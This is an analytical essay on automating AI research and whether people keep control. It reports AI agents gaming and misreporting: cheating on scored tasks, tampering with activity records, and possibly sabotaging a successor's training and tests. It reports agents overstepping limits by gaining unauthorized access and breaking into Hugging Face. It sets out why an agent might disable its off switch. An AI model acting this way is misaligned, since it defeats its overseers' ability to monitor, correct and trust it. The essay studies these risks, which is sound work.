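Delegating research to AI agents is more worrying because developers can't reliably tell whether an agent is aligned. Pistillo and colleagues point out that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model trained to be misaligned. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to put in charge of research.

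A misaligned agent in that position could influence the models that come after it, in what Pistillo and colleagues call a "misalignment cycle":

- The agent works on its successor's training. It might corrupt the data or the system that assigns rewards, or steer effort away from research that would reduce misalignment.
- It also works on the tests, and can sabotage them so that the successor looks safe.
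- The developer, unaware of the problem, uses the successor for its own research.
- The successor repeats the process with greater abilities, and its developers find it harder to catch.

The first flaw could be accidental, such as a scoring trick that training reinforced without anyone noticing, and the resulting model might then help write the next scorer. Anthropic likewise warns that rare misbehaviour in today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. Deliberate sabotage would be harder to detect than an accident, because the agent would be trying to hide it. However, the full cycle remains a prediction, and neither Pistillo and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues report a case in which an agent passed its own aims to a successor.

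### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known failure so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on hacking tasks and intended each to work in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their activity.

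This is strong evidence that a leading developer can't guarantee its agents' behaviour. The attempt to alter the records is especially relevant because reviewers rely on them. But the agents were taking a hacking test, not running OpenAI's research, and Chan and colleagues use the case to illustrate how agents can escape containment. They give no indication that the agents tried to influence a later model.

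OpenAI's response also counts against the idea that competition always overrides caution. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed this incident, and OpenAI kept some work paused for longer while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and rose faster after the incident. But an attack on another company is hard to overlook. A small change to a successor model's training data would harm nobody outside the laboratory at first, so it would not give the developer the same reason to stop.

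### Could aligned systems repair the flaws or call a halt?

Anthropic raises the possibility that automated research could correct itself. Models might be aligned enough and good enough at research to find solutions to the alignment problem that people have missed. If they found none, they might be wise enough to halt development. OpenAI similarly argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher.

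This works only if each generation removes flaws faster than it adds or inherits them. If misalignment falls by 20% with each new model, about 11% of the original amount remains after ten generations. If it instead grows by 20% each time, there is about six times as much. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth, and the same research process could move from one to the other as models change.

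Repair may not win by default. Pistillo and colleagues observe that AI reviewers may share blind spots with the agents they check. A model that acts to preserve its aims also has no reason to remove them from its successor. Alignment is hard to measure, so training may improve it more slowly than other qualities. Repair also competes with other uses of computing power. Mint reports that in a sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety work about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven portion.

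Self-correction may still be possible, but only if the first agents to run the research process are already trustworthy enough to improve on themselves. A developer that waits for good evidence of this might benefit greatly from automated alignment research. Handing over the process a generation too early could start the misalignment cycle, even with much the same technology.

If agents can only recommend a halt, people keep control, but managers who fear losing a race may ignore the advice. If agents can impose a halt and also decide when to resume, they hold the authority that marks the last stage of the handoff, even if they use it well. Developers could instead let agents stop work but leave every decision to proceed to people. This would limit the damage from an agent's bad decision, since an unnecessary stop is usually easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model. People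 would still have to review the stops, because a misaligned agent could use them to block the safety experiments most likely to expose it.

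## The view that competition will remove control even if AI systems obey

The misalignment cycle requires an AI system with aims its developer never intended, but several writers argue that people could lose control over the course of AI development without such a system. On their account, firms and states hand decisions to AI systems because rivals that do so are pulling ahead. Each system may do what its owner asks, and each handover may make sense to the people who agree to it, but together the handovers leave people with little say over where AI development is going.

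The earliest versions of the argument still relied on AI systems that served their users badly, though not on systems that rebelled.

### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the premise that trial and error works only for goals that somebody can measure fairly quickly. A political campaign can test many messages and keep whichever makes a voter most likely to support its candidate, but it can't use the same method to help the voter work out whether electing that candidate would bring about the society they want. Machine learning lets organisations try vastly more strategies, so Christiano expects it to improve their pursuit of measurable goals more than their pursuit of other goals. Police forces would improve more at lowering reported crime than at preventing crime, and companies would improve more at raising profits than at giving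 customers something of value.

For a while, people would notice these failures and improve the measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct unaided, and AI systems that also pursue measurable goals would take over that work. Christiano thinks there may never be a clear moment when people agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for some time. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

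Christiano presents this loss of control as a result of failing to solve alignment. In one of his examples, investors try to use their profits to change the world, and their AI advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Because those advisers aren't obedient, the example shows how people could lose control without a revolt, but not how they could lose it to systems that do as they are told.

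### Processes that nobody directs

The AI researcher Andrew Critch looks for the danger in how firms interact rather than in any one AI system. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and she catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. Someone who wants to keep her away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than hers alone.

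Critch's main example is a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, because companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with each other faster than regulators can follow. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court, and even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive. Managers lose their jobs first in one version of the story, engineers go first in another, and in a third banks automate instead of dropping out. All three end the same way, because competition keeps rewarding faster production. Critch concludes that correcting or shutting down a single company would not be enough, and that societies would also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

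The weak point in Critch's story is its assumption that companies would pursue objectives that training produced and nobody can read. Critics point out that a company whose AI served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, and the shareholders could then spend the profits as they wished. The story holds only if there is a reason competition would favour companies that stop serving anyone.

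### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, offers such a reason. Natural selection does not depend on genes. It applies to anything that meets three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: individuals differ. AI agents already differ in their goals, abilities and constraints.
- Retention: each version resembles the one before. Developers reuse code, data and training methods, and copy rivals' successful designs.
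- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Customers adopt some AI products and abandon the rest, much as they abandoned the web browser Internet Explorer for Chrome.

Hendrycks thinks competition will favour agents with weaker constraints. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the second will tend to make more money. A company's managers choose which instruction to give, and an agent that follows the looser one is still obeying them. This part of the argument therefore applies even if developers solve alignment.

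Hendrycks goes further and predicts that the most successful agents will deceive people and seek power. That does not follow from Lewontin's conditions alone, because the outcome depends on what makes a variant spread. Dogs meet all three conditions, and breeders mostly favoured animals that people could live with. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps an AI system spread, but adds that merely appearing useful does too. He also accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition on which selection depends.

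### Why institutions have served people

The fullest version of the argument comes from Kulveit and colleagues' *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Like Critch, they argue that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems have served people partly because people control them explicitly, such as through voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions needed people's labour, consent and attention and had to offer something in return. AI could weaken both this explicit control and institutions' dependence on people.

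Companies need workers and managers, so they pay wages, and how people spend those wages guides what companies produce. If AI systems do the work and make the business decisions more cheaply, most people lose their earnings and with them their influence over production. More of the economy can then serve other buyers, including other automated companies.

Culture has depended on people to create ideas, choose among them and pass them on. This limited how harmful an idea could become, because a society that adopted beliefs that badly harmed its members would produce less and lose ground to others. Once machines do the work, such a society need not fall behind. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) finds this point persuasive, though it disputes most of the wider case. AI systems could also learn to hold people's attention by exploiting their weaknesses.

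States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, but a government that draws its revenue from automated companies and uses machines for policing has less to fear from a general strike or a mutiny. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with states that live on oil income and so depend less on their citizens' work. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and they illustrate disempowerment better than the paper's description suggests, because their rulers spend a good deal on keeping citizens comfortable while giving them almost no say.

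A loss of human control in one of these systems tends to cause losses in the others. When automated companies supply most of the tax revenue, a government has more reason to please them than to please voters. The same government can use AI to influence what people read and believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. People who have grown used to AI companions and advisers may then see less reason to object when companies replace the remaining human managers. Attempts at repair can also backfire. If a state took over the AI companies to protect workers, it would gain their revenue and need its taxpayers even less. A government that no longer depended on its people would have less reason to slow AI development if they asked it to.

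Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence relative to AI systems but their own lives may improve, from absolute disempowerment, in which people become unable to secure what they need. They consider extinction a plausible end point, because other uses would compete for the resources needed to keep people alive and flourishing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence, and that dependence alone need not lead to permanent disempowerment. A city depends completely on its water company, for example, but can still regulate it.

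### A model of selection among firms

Competition could spread delegation through a market within a decade even if no manager ever changed their mind. Suppose that firms that delegate their decisions to AI start with 5% of a market and grow 10% faster per quarter than firms that don't. The ratio of the delegating firms' share to the other firms' share starts at 1 to 19 and rises by a factor of 1.1 each quarter. Delegating firms therefore have half the market after t quarters, where 1.1 to the power t equals 19, so t = ln 19 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 31 quarters, which is just under eight years. If they grow 30% faster, it takes about 11 quarters.

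| Quarters | Delegating firms' share (10% advantage) | Delegating firms' share (30% advantage) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 12% | 42% |
| 20 | 26% | 91% |
| 30 | 48% | 99% |
| 40 | 70% | almost 100% |

The change is easy to overlook at first. With the 10% advantage, delegating firms gain less than half a percentage point of market share in the first quarter, but about 2.4 points a quarter once they hold half the market. Firms that refuse to delegate may still be growing and profitable throughout, even as their share of the economy shrinks.

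The advantage is an assumption, not an estimate, and the model leaves out several things that could reduce it. For example, delegating firms may fail more often. If one in twenty of them collapsed each quarter, a 10% advantage would shrink to 4.5% (1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045), and reaching half the market would take about 67 quarters instead of 31. At a failure rate of about 9%, the advantage would disappear. But failures reduce the advantage only if they hurt the firm itself. If the harm falls on outsiders who can't claim compensation, the firm keeps growing.

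Customers may also prefer human decisions. If a fifth of the market would buy only from firms where people decide, delegating firms would still reach half of the whole market in about 34 quarters, but could never have more than 80%. This preference would keep people making decisions in part of the market but do little to slow the decline of human judgement elsewhere.

Regulation could have the largest effect, because it can change the advantage firms get from delegating decisions to AI. A law that made every firm leave certain decisions to people would remove the benefit of delegating them among firms under that law, though a competitor abroad might still gain. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) includes this in a theory of selection at several levels, in which AI agents compete on accuracy and profit while institutions act as a counterweight.

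The advantage may also depend on how many firms have already delegated. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) draws on evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads while it does better than average and can settle into a stable mixture with others. If delegating helps mainly because rivals are slower, the benefit will fall as more of them catch up. If the advantage dropped to zero once delegating firms held 60% of the market, the other firms would keep the remaining 40%. It is unclear whether the real advantage would shrink like this. Firms run by AI might find it easier to deal with one another than with people, as in Critch's production web, in which case the advantage would grow as more firms delegated.

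### Whether owners keep control

The model also does not specify whom the delegating firms serve. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they would keep serving their owners. If AI systems replace workers but own nothing, all income goes to the people who hold capital, and an obedient AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition among AI workers that are easily copied might push those wages down, and governments could tax the rest. People with money would also remain the main customers for culture. On this view, a few people end up with extreme power, which is a serious danger but a different one from humanity as a whole losing control.

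In a hypothetical economy, ten people produce 100 units of income. They share 60 equally as wages, and the one who owns the companies also takes the other 40 as profit, so she receives 46 and everyone else receives 6. AI then doubles output to 200 and makes labour worthless, so she receives everything. A 50% tax, shared equally among all ten, would give the other nine 10 units each, more than they earned before. But they would depend entirely on the tax, and they could no longer threaten to stop working if the government abolished it.

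The ownership objection is therefore strong against the claim that everyone loses control, but much weaker against the claim that most people do, because nine of the ten have lost most of their share in any collective control over the course of AI development.

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument also doubt that legal ownership would keep even the owners in charge. The British government acts in the name of the King, who decides very little of what it does. Similarly, a company's AI may obey the company's rules and pursue its growth targets without serving its shareholders. Shareholders could still legally change those targets, so this argument works only if they no longer understand the business well enough to do so, or if changing course would cost them too much.

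### Whether an obedient AI would warn its users

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether the people in charge would let competition remove human control. A few dozen people might run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If alignment worked, each could have a truthful AI assistant, far more intelligent than any adviser today, that explained where events were heading. They would have strong reasons to prevent the loss of control, few others to bargain with, and AI to help them reach an agreement. The essay accepts that all humans could lose power even with alignment solved, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

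A firm that acts alone on its AI's warning can still lose market share. Suppose a firm with 10% of the market accepts its AI's advice that universal delegation would end badly, and keeps people in charge while all its rivals delegate. If delegating gives the rivals the 10% advantage from the earlier calculation, the firm's share falls to 1.6% in five years. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues in an interview with Rob Wiblin that competition can drive a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly aligned with them. The outcome then depends on whether the rivals can make an agreement that holds, which even a completely obedient AI may be unable to guarantee.

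Some evidence suggests that delegation could help with such agreements. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which a group had to reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when their members chose or programmed agents to play for them, probably because this committed members to a strategy they could not change during the game. But these participants had one agreed target, whereas companies want different things and can reprogram their agents whenever a rival gains ground.

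People may also not want to hear the warning. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to construct the strongest case for the view it criticises, and imagines customers who prefer AI systems that play down the long-term risks. Truthful systems remain on sale, but most people dismiss them as biased. The systems in this story are somewhat misaligned, so the story doesn't quite show that obedient AI would fail. Part of the dispute is over what "aligned" means. An AI that gives a user the reassurance he asks for is aligned with his immediate wishes, though perhaps not with what he would want on reflection.

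### Competition, welfare and resistance

Competition between firms and between states is much older than AI, and living standards have risen enormously alongside it over the past two centuries. One could reasonably expect this to continue. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition helped people partly because the competitors needed them. An employer short of skilled workers has to raise wages, and a state that needs healthy soldiers and productive taxpayers has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals. If that explains most of the improvement, we can learn little from the historical record about an economy that can do without human labour.

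The need for labour may not explain most of the support that states give people. States also support pensioners and people too ill to work, and laws, voting rights and moral conviction have protected people whom no employer needed. But these protections developed in societies where most adults worked, and where those who didn't usually had relatives who did. Nobody has seen how well they last when almost no one's work is needed.

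Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios on sociological grounds. He objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show societies heading for disaster with hardly any opposition. He attributes this to technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. In practice, people interpret a new technology, argue over it and organise against it, and their reactions can slow or reverse its spread. He thinks that merely expecting very advanced AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives.

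This is a good reason to doubt any smooth forecast, including the steady curve of the selection model, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Strikes work because employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. Resistance therefore seems more likely to work early, while companies and governments still depend on human labour. But the harms would be less visible then, and fewer people would have a reason to join. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests, more optimistically, that a slow process leaves time to understand the problem and respond with better tools, though this depends on people noticing the loss while they can still do something about it.

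### Attempts to measure disempowerment

The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions against their values. In some, users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and apparently sent what Claude wrote. A few later regretted it, saying the messages had not sounded like them.

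Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't explain the increase, which may reflect a change in who leaves feedback.

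They also found that users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to conversations in general. Developers use such approval in training, which could lead a model to take over decisions that users would later wish they had made themselves. This is close to Christiano's first scenario, with approval as the easily measured goal. A preference model, which scores answers during training, sometimes gave the more disempowering response a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to reward honest and harmless answers.

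Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who worked on both the study and the original gradual disempowerment paper, distinguish the two ideas. A person who relies on Claude for every message to a partner can still vote, strike and change jobs, and the economy may stop needing someone who still thinks clearly. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link through the workplace. Before AI agents replace people, teams of people and AI systems may outcompete people working without AI. If those teams' work reflects their human members' values less faithfully, a growing part of the economy and culture will too.

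Measuring the influence of people in general is harder. For culture, *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index with four parts: how much of what people read and watch is mainly human work, how far people rather than AI systems choose what to distribute, how much people interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-made and AI-selected culture is compared with human culture. The index is a weighted average, and each country would set its own weights.

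An average like this could miss the loss of control it is meant to detect. With equal weights, a country that scored 0.6 on every part would get the same overall score as one that scored 0.9 for production, 0.8 for interaction, 0.6 for diversity and 0.1 for selection, although AI systems in the second country would decide almost everything that people saw. The lowest score may be more informative than the average, since losing control of one stage can be enough to lose control of the result. The index also does not record whether people could regain control of that stage, which is the difference between depending on AI and being permanently disempowered by it.

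## The view that people can keep steering with the help of AI

Several AI researchers, including some who run the leading companies, think people can keep choosing the goals of AI development and making its largest decisions while AI systems do most of the research and help check it. Most of them accept that alignment is unsolved and that competition pushes companies to move fast. They think people can handle both problems while development continues, partly because AI can help people supervise AI.

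### Services in place of an independent agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) set out an early and detailed version of this view. Drexler started from how developers produce AI systems and what people use them for, which is mostly to perform particular tasks, or "services". Earlier writers had mostly imagined very advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. Drexler's example of a service that could far exceed human ability and still be safe is language translation, because turning one text into another well doesn't require plans for the rest of the world.

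AI research also consists of tasks, so AI services can take it over one task at a time. One service might design a new model while another tests it, and the results would include better services for AI research. Like Good, Drexler therefore expects AI to speed up its own development, but without any one machine rewriting itself. In his model, agents are one product that developers can make, and research can advance without them.

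People can keep control of such a process from outside the research loop. Drexler distinguishes participating in research from guiding and monitoring it. Participation makes each step wait for people, but they can choose which services to develop and watch the results while the research runs at full speed. He also argues that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. The earlier calculation with Amdahl's law supports this argument, at least while those decisions take a small share of the total time.

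Drexler meant his model partly as a description and partly as advice. The description is now only partly accurate. It fits AlphaEvolve well, since one component writes programs, another scores them, and neither needs any larger aim. But companies have since built general-purpose agents and used them for research itself. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its agents limited hacking tasks, and the agents combined to go far beyond them. Drexler foresaw this kind of trouble, warning that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build and that researchers needed to study when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent. His advice is still sound. A company that wants people to stay in charge can divide its research into narrow tasks and have separate systems check each other's work.

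### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist committed themselves to a version of this view (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and that it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They said a key long-term role for people will be to decide what is worth doing. They still plan to build an automated AI researcher, but want it to remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". They expect that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff.

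This is softer than some of the company's earlier language. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that Pachocki predicted "a whole research lab in a data center" in March, though with people in charge and setting the goals. The Decoder left open whether OpenAI had changed its emphasis for technical or social reasons.

Altman and Pachocki also see automated research as a way to keep control, because they think people will need AI's help to solve alignment in time.

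Anthropic describes a similar arrangement as one of three possible futures. In it, AI development is substantially automated, but people still set research directions, judge results, and work with AI to build the tools that verify its output. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading into this future, but it doesn't argue that development would stop there. In its third scenario, AI systems build their own successors.

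OpenAI has also written the division of labour into its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values in the October 29, 2026 version as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build on its models direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model within both.

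Faithfulness here means more than literal obedience. If a user asks for help comparing job offers, the model may consider that she once mentioned wanting predictable hours, but it should state this assumption so that she can correct it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as his decision not to send it.

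The same restraint applies to larger goals. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, OpenAI would in effect be settling moral questions for everyone who used them. A model built as OpenAI intends would resemble one of Drexler's services, because it would leave the larger purpose to people. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

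### How one model could help align the next

A written standard helps only if developers can tell whether a model meets it, which becomes harder as models overtake the people who test them. The proposed solution is to advance in small steps and use each trusted model to help check the next. Pachocki wants researchers to build up safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, for more and more capable models. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out such a plan in detail. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and describe the plan in order to criticise it:

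1. People establish that a first agent is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of this agent work with human researchers on ways to align a slightly more capable successor.
3. Together they estimate the probability that the successor is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the successor, which joins the research on the model after it.
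5. The cycle repeats, with agents doing a larger share of the work each time.

The plan is attractive because nobody has to judge a system far more capable than themselves. People could not check a superintelligence unaided, but with a trusted AI assistant they might be able to check a slightly better one, then use that one to check the next. The argument resembles mathematical induction, which proves a claim for every case by proving the first case and proving that each case implies the next. Unlike in a mathematical proof, each step here carries some risk of failure.

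The plan needs a trustworthy first agent, small gaps between generations, and estimates that are accurate as well as reassuring. Producing a convincing but wrong estimate is much worse than failing to find a way to align the successor, because people and agents will know if they have failed and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues think such an estimate could arise even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work, partly because of the limits of human review.

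### How small risks add up

If n independent steps each succeed with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of getting through 20 steps is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, which leaves almost a one-in-five chance of failing somewhere. To have a 95% chance of getting through all 20, each step would have to succeed 99.74% of the time, or fail about once in 390 tries.

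Developers can reach such a figure by making fewer mistakes or by catching more of them before the successor starts working. The table gives the chance that no flaw gets through in 20 steps.

| Flaws caught before use | Flaw arises in 1% of steps | Flaw arises in 5% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
| 75% | 95% | 78% |
| 95% | 99% | 95% |

If flaws arise in 1% of steps, checks that catch 75% of them are enough for a 95% chance of success. If flaws arise in 5% of steps, the checks have to catch about 95% of the flaws for the same chance.

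Several imperfect checks could together reach that level, but only if they miss different flaws. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 4% of flaws get past both, but if they miss the same flaws, 20% do. Bowkis and colleagues expect research agents' misses to overlap considerably, because the agents share parameters, training processes and data. A large body of apparently separate evidence may therefore be much weaker than it seems.

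Taking smaller steps between generations makes the whole process safer only if halving the gap cuts the risk of each step by more than half, because it also doubles the number of steps. For example, 40 steps at a 0.5% risk each are about as dangerous as 20 steps at 1%. The risk may well fall by more than half, since a model only slightly different from its predecessor should hold fewer surprises, but nobody has measured this.

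These calculations also assume that a single failure is final. Suppose instead that a flaw arises in 1% of steps, and that each later step has a 10% chance of repairing it. The chance that the current model is sound then levels off at 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. Without repair, it would fall to about 37% after 100 steps and keep falling. In the long run, even a modest ability to repair flaws can therefore matter more than a very low rate of new ones. This holds only if the flawed model does not prevent people from repairing it or do irreversible harm first.

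### Corrigibility

A system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. This is hard to arrange because a system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being stopped. Suppose an agent scores 100 points for finishing its task and estimates a 10% chance that its operators will shut it down first. Its expected score is 90 if it leaves the off switch alone and 100 if it disables the switch.

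Designers could try to compensate the agent with points for being shut down. If they give it fewer than 100, it still prefers to disable the switch. If they give it more, it has a reason to provoke a shutdown. At exactly 100 it is indifferent, so it has no reason to resist shutdown, but also no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into its successor. Corrigibility therefore seems to require an agent that actively supports human correction rather than merely tolerating it.

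According to Mowshowitz, a new section of the October Model Spec requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, to make their actions easy to follow, and to report any sign that they are misaligned or that somebody has compromised their oversight. They may disagree with a decision, but they should do so openly. Elsewhere the document forbids models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. That rule would matter a great deal for an agent that directs other agents or trains its successor.

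Corrigibility could support the stepwise plan because developers would not have to get a model's values right at the first attempt, provided the model let them try again. A corrigible agent that discovered a flaw in its successor's reward system would report it, which would interrupt the misalignment cycle early.

Relying on corrigibility has weaknesses, however. Developers have to instil it through the same imperfect training that shapes the rest of a model's behaviour. Pachocki reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident respected a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of scope and went against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. An agent could likewise accept an order to stop while finding another way to escape control. Corrigibility also helps only if people notice that something needs correcting. And a fully corrigible model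 would obey whoever controlled it, including a thief or a would-be dictator, unless its developer had built in limits that nobody could override.

Pachocki puts more long-term weight on what he calls value alignment, in which a model holds human values whether or not it believes anyone is watching. Good values would limit the damage when oversight fails, and corrigibility would let people change the values if they turned out to be wrong. The two can conflict, since a model with firm values may see an order to change them as harmful. The view that people can keep steering requires the model to accept correction in most of these conflicts, because otherwise people would depend on its judgement about when to let them steer.

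### Agents as alignment researchers

The stepwise plan also assumes that AI agents can do useful alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the April study, which tested this directly by having agents investigate how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a future system that surpasses them. Researchers train the strong model on the weak model's answers. If the weak model scores 60% on a task and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, then a strong model that scores 70% after training on the weak model's answers has recovered half the gap.

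The two researchers reached 23% by refining four of the most promising existing methods. The agents that reached 97% were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, and all of them could share findings on a forum and submit ideas to a server for scoring. They cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison is uneven because the agents built on the human baseline and worked for a total of 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour days, while the researchers spent at most 14 person-days. Even so, few research groups could buy 100 days of skilled human work for $18,000.

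The agents' methods transferred unevenly. The best one, developed on chat tasks, recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so the result may reflect a weak trial rather than a lasting limit. But Anthropic also observed that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they worked with.

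Some of the agents also cheated. On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, and concluded that people still need to inspect both results and methods.

The study also found that agents did much better when people gave each of them a different starting point, even a vague one. Without this, they soon converged on similar ideas, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. They did badly when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps. In this case at least, people steered best by varying the starting points and leaving the method to the agents.

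In a follow-up study in August 2026, Anthropic came closer to testing one step of the plan. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct alignment failures in a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

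This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, at least for failures that researchers already know how to measure. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work across the study. A more basic problem, according to the full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them, so agents have nothing to optimise against. These failures are also the most likely to pass through a step undetected.

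### Who picks the better next step

If AI does the work, people need to be good at deciding what work it should do. Anthropic tested a small version of this skill by comparing the next steps its models proposed with those researchers had taken in sessions on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Its best model usually beat researchers who had taken a detour, but not those who had chosen well. The models saw only the work up to the moment of choice, while the judge, another copy of Claude, could also see how the session ended.

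On the 129 detours, the best model's win rate rose from 51% in November 2025 (Opus 4.5) to 64% in April 2026 (Mythos Preview). On 127 strong choices, models won 20% of comparisons. As a rough estimate, if a share d of a researcher's decisions are detours, Mythos Preview would win 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d) of all comparisons. It would therefore have the better judgement overall only if more than about 68% of the researcher's choices were poor, and good researchers presumably do better than that. A researcher could still gain a lot by asking the model when she is unsure, provided she can recognise when she is likely to be wrong.

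The models' poor results against strong choices also make it less likely that the judge simply preferred proposals from its own model family, though they can't rule out a smaller bias. The test covers only the next move within an investigation, not the choice of what to investigate.

### By ability or by choice

People currently set the direction of AI research partly because they are better at it than AI agents are. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. Between January and July, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Some of the company's researchers complain that agents lack taste and produce "AI slop".

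People's advantage in ideas may not last. One OpenAI researcher told the company of having "no confidence" that people would keep their lead for long, Infobae reports. Another, who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra, said the main idea had come from a person but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Anthropic suspects that research taste is just another skill that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire. It adds that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so agents could drive much of the progress without great taste. In its August study, agents that started from a direction suggested by a person did no better than those that didn't. The starting points in the April study may have helped mainly because they were varied, rather than because people thought of them.

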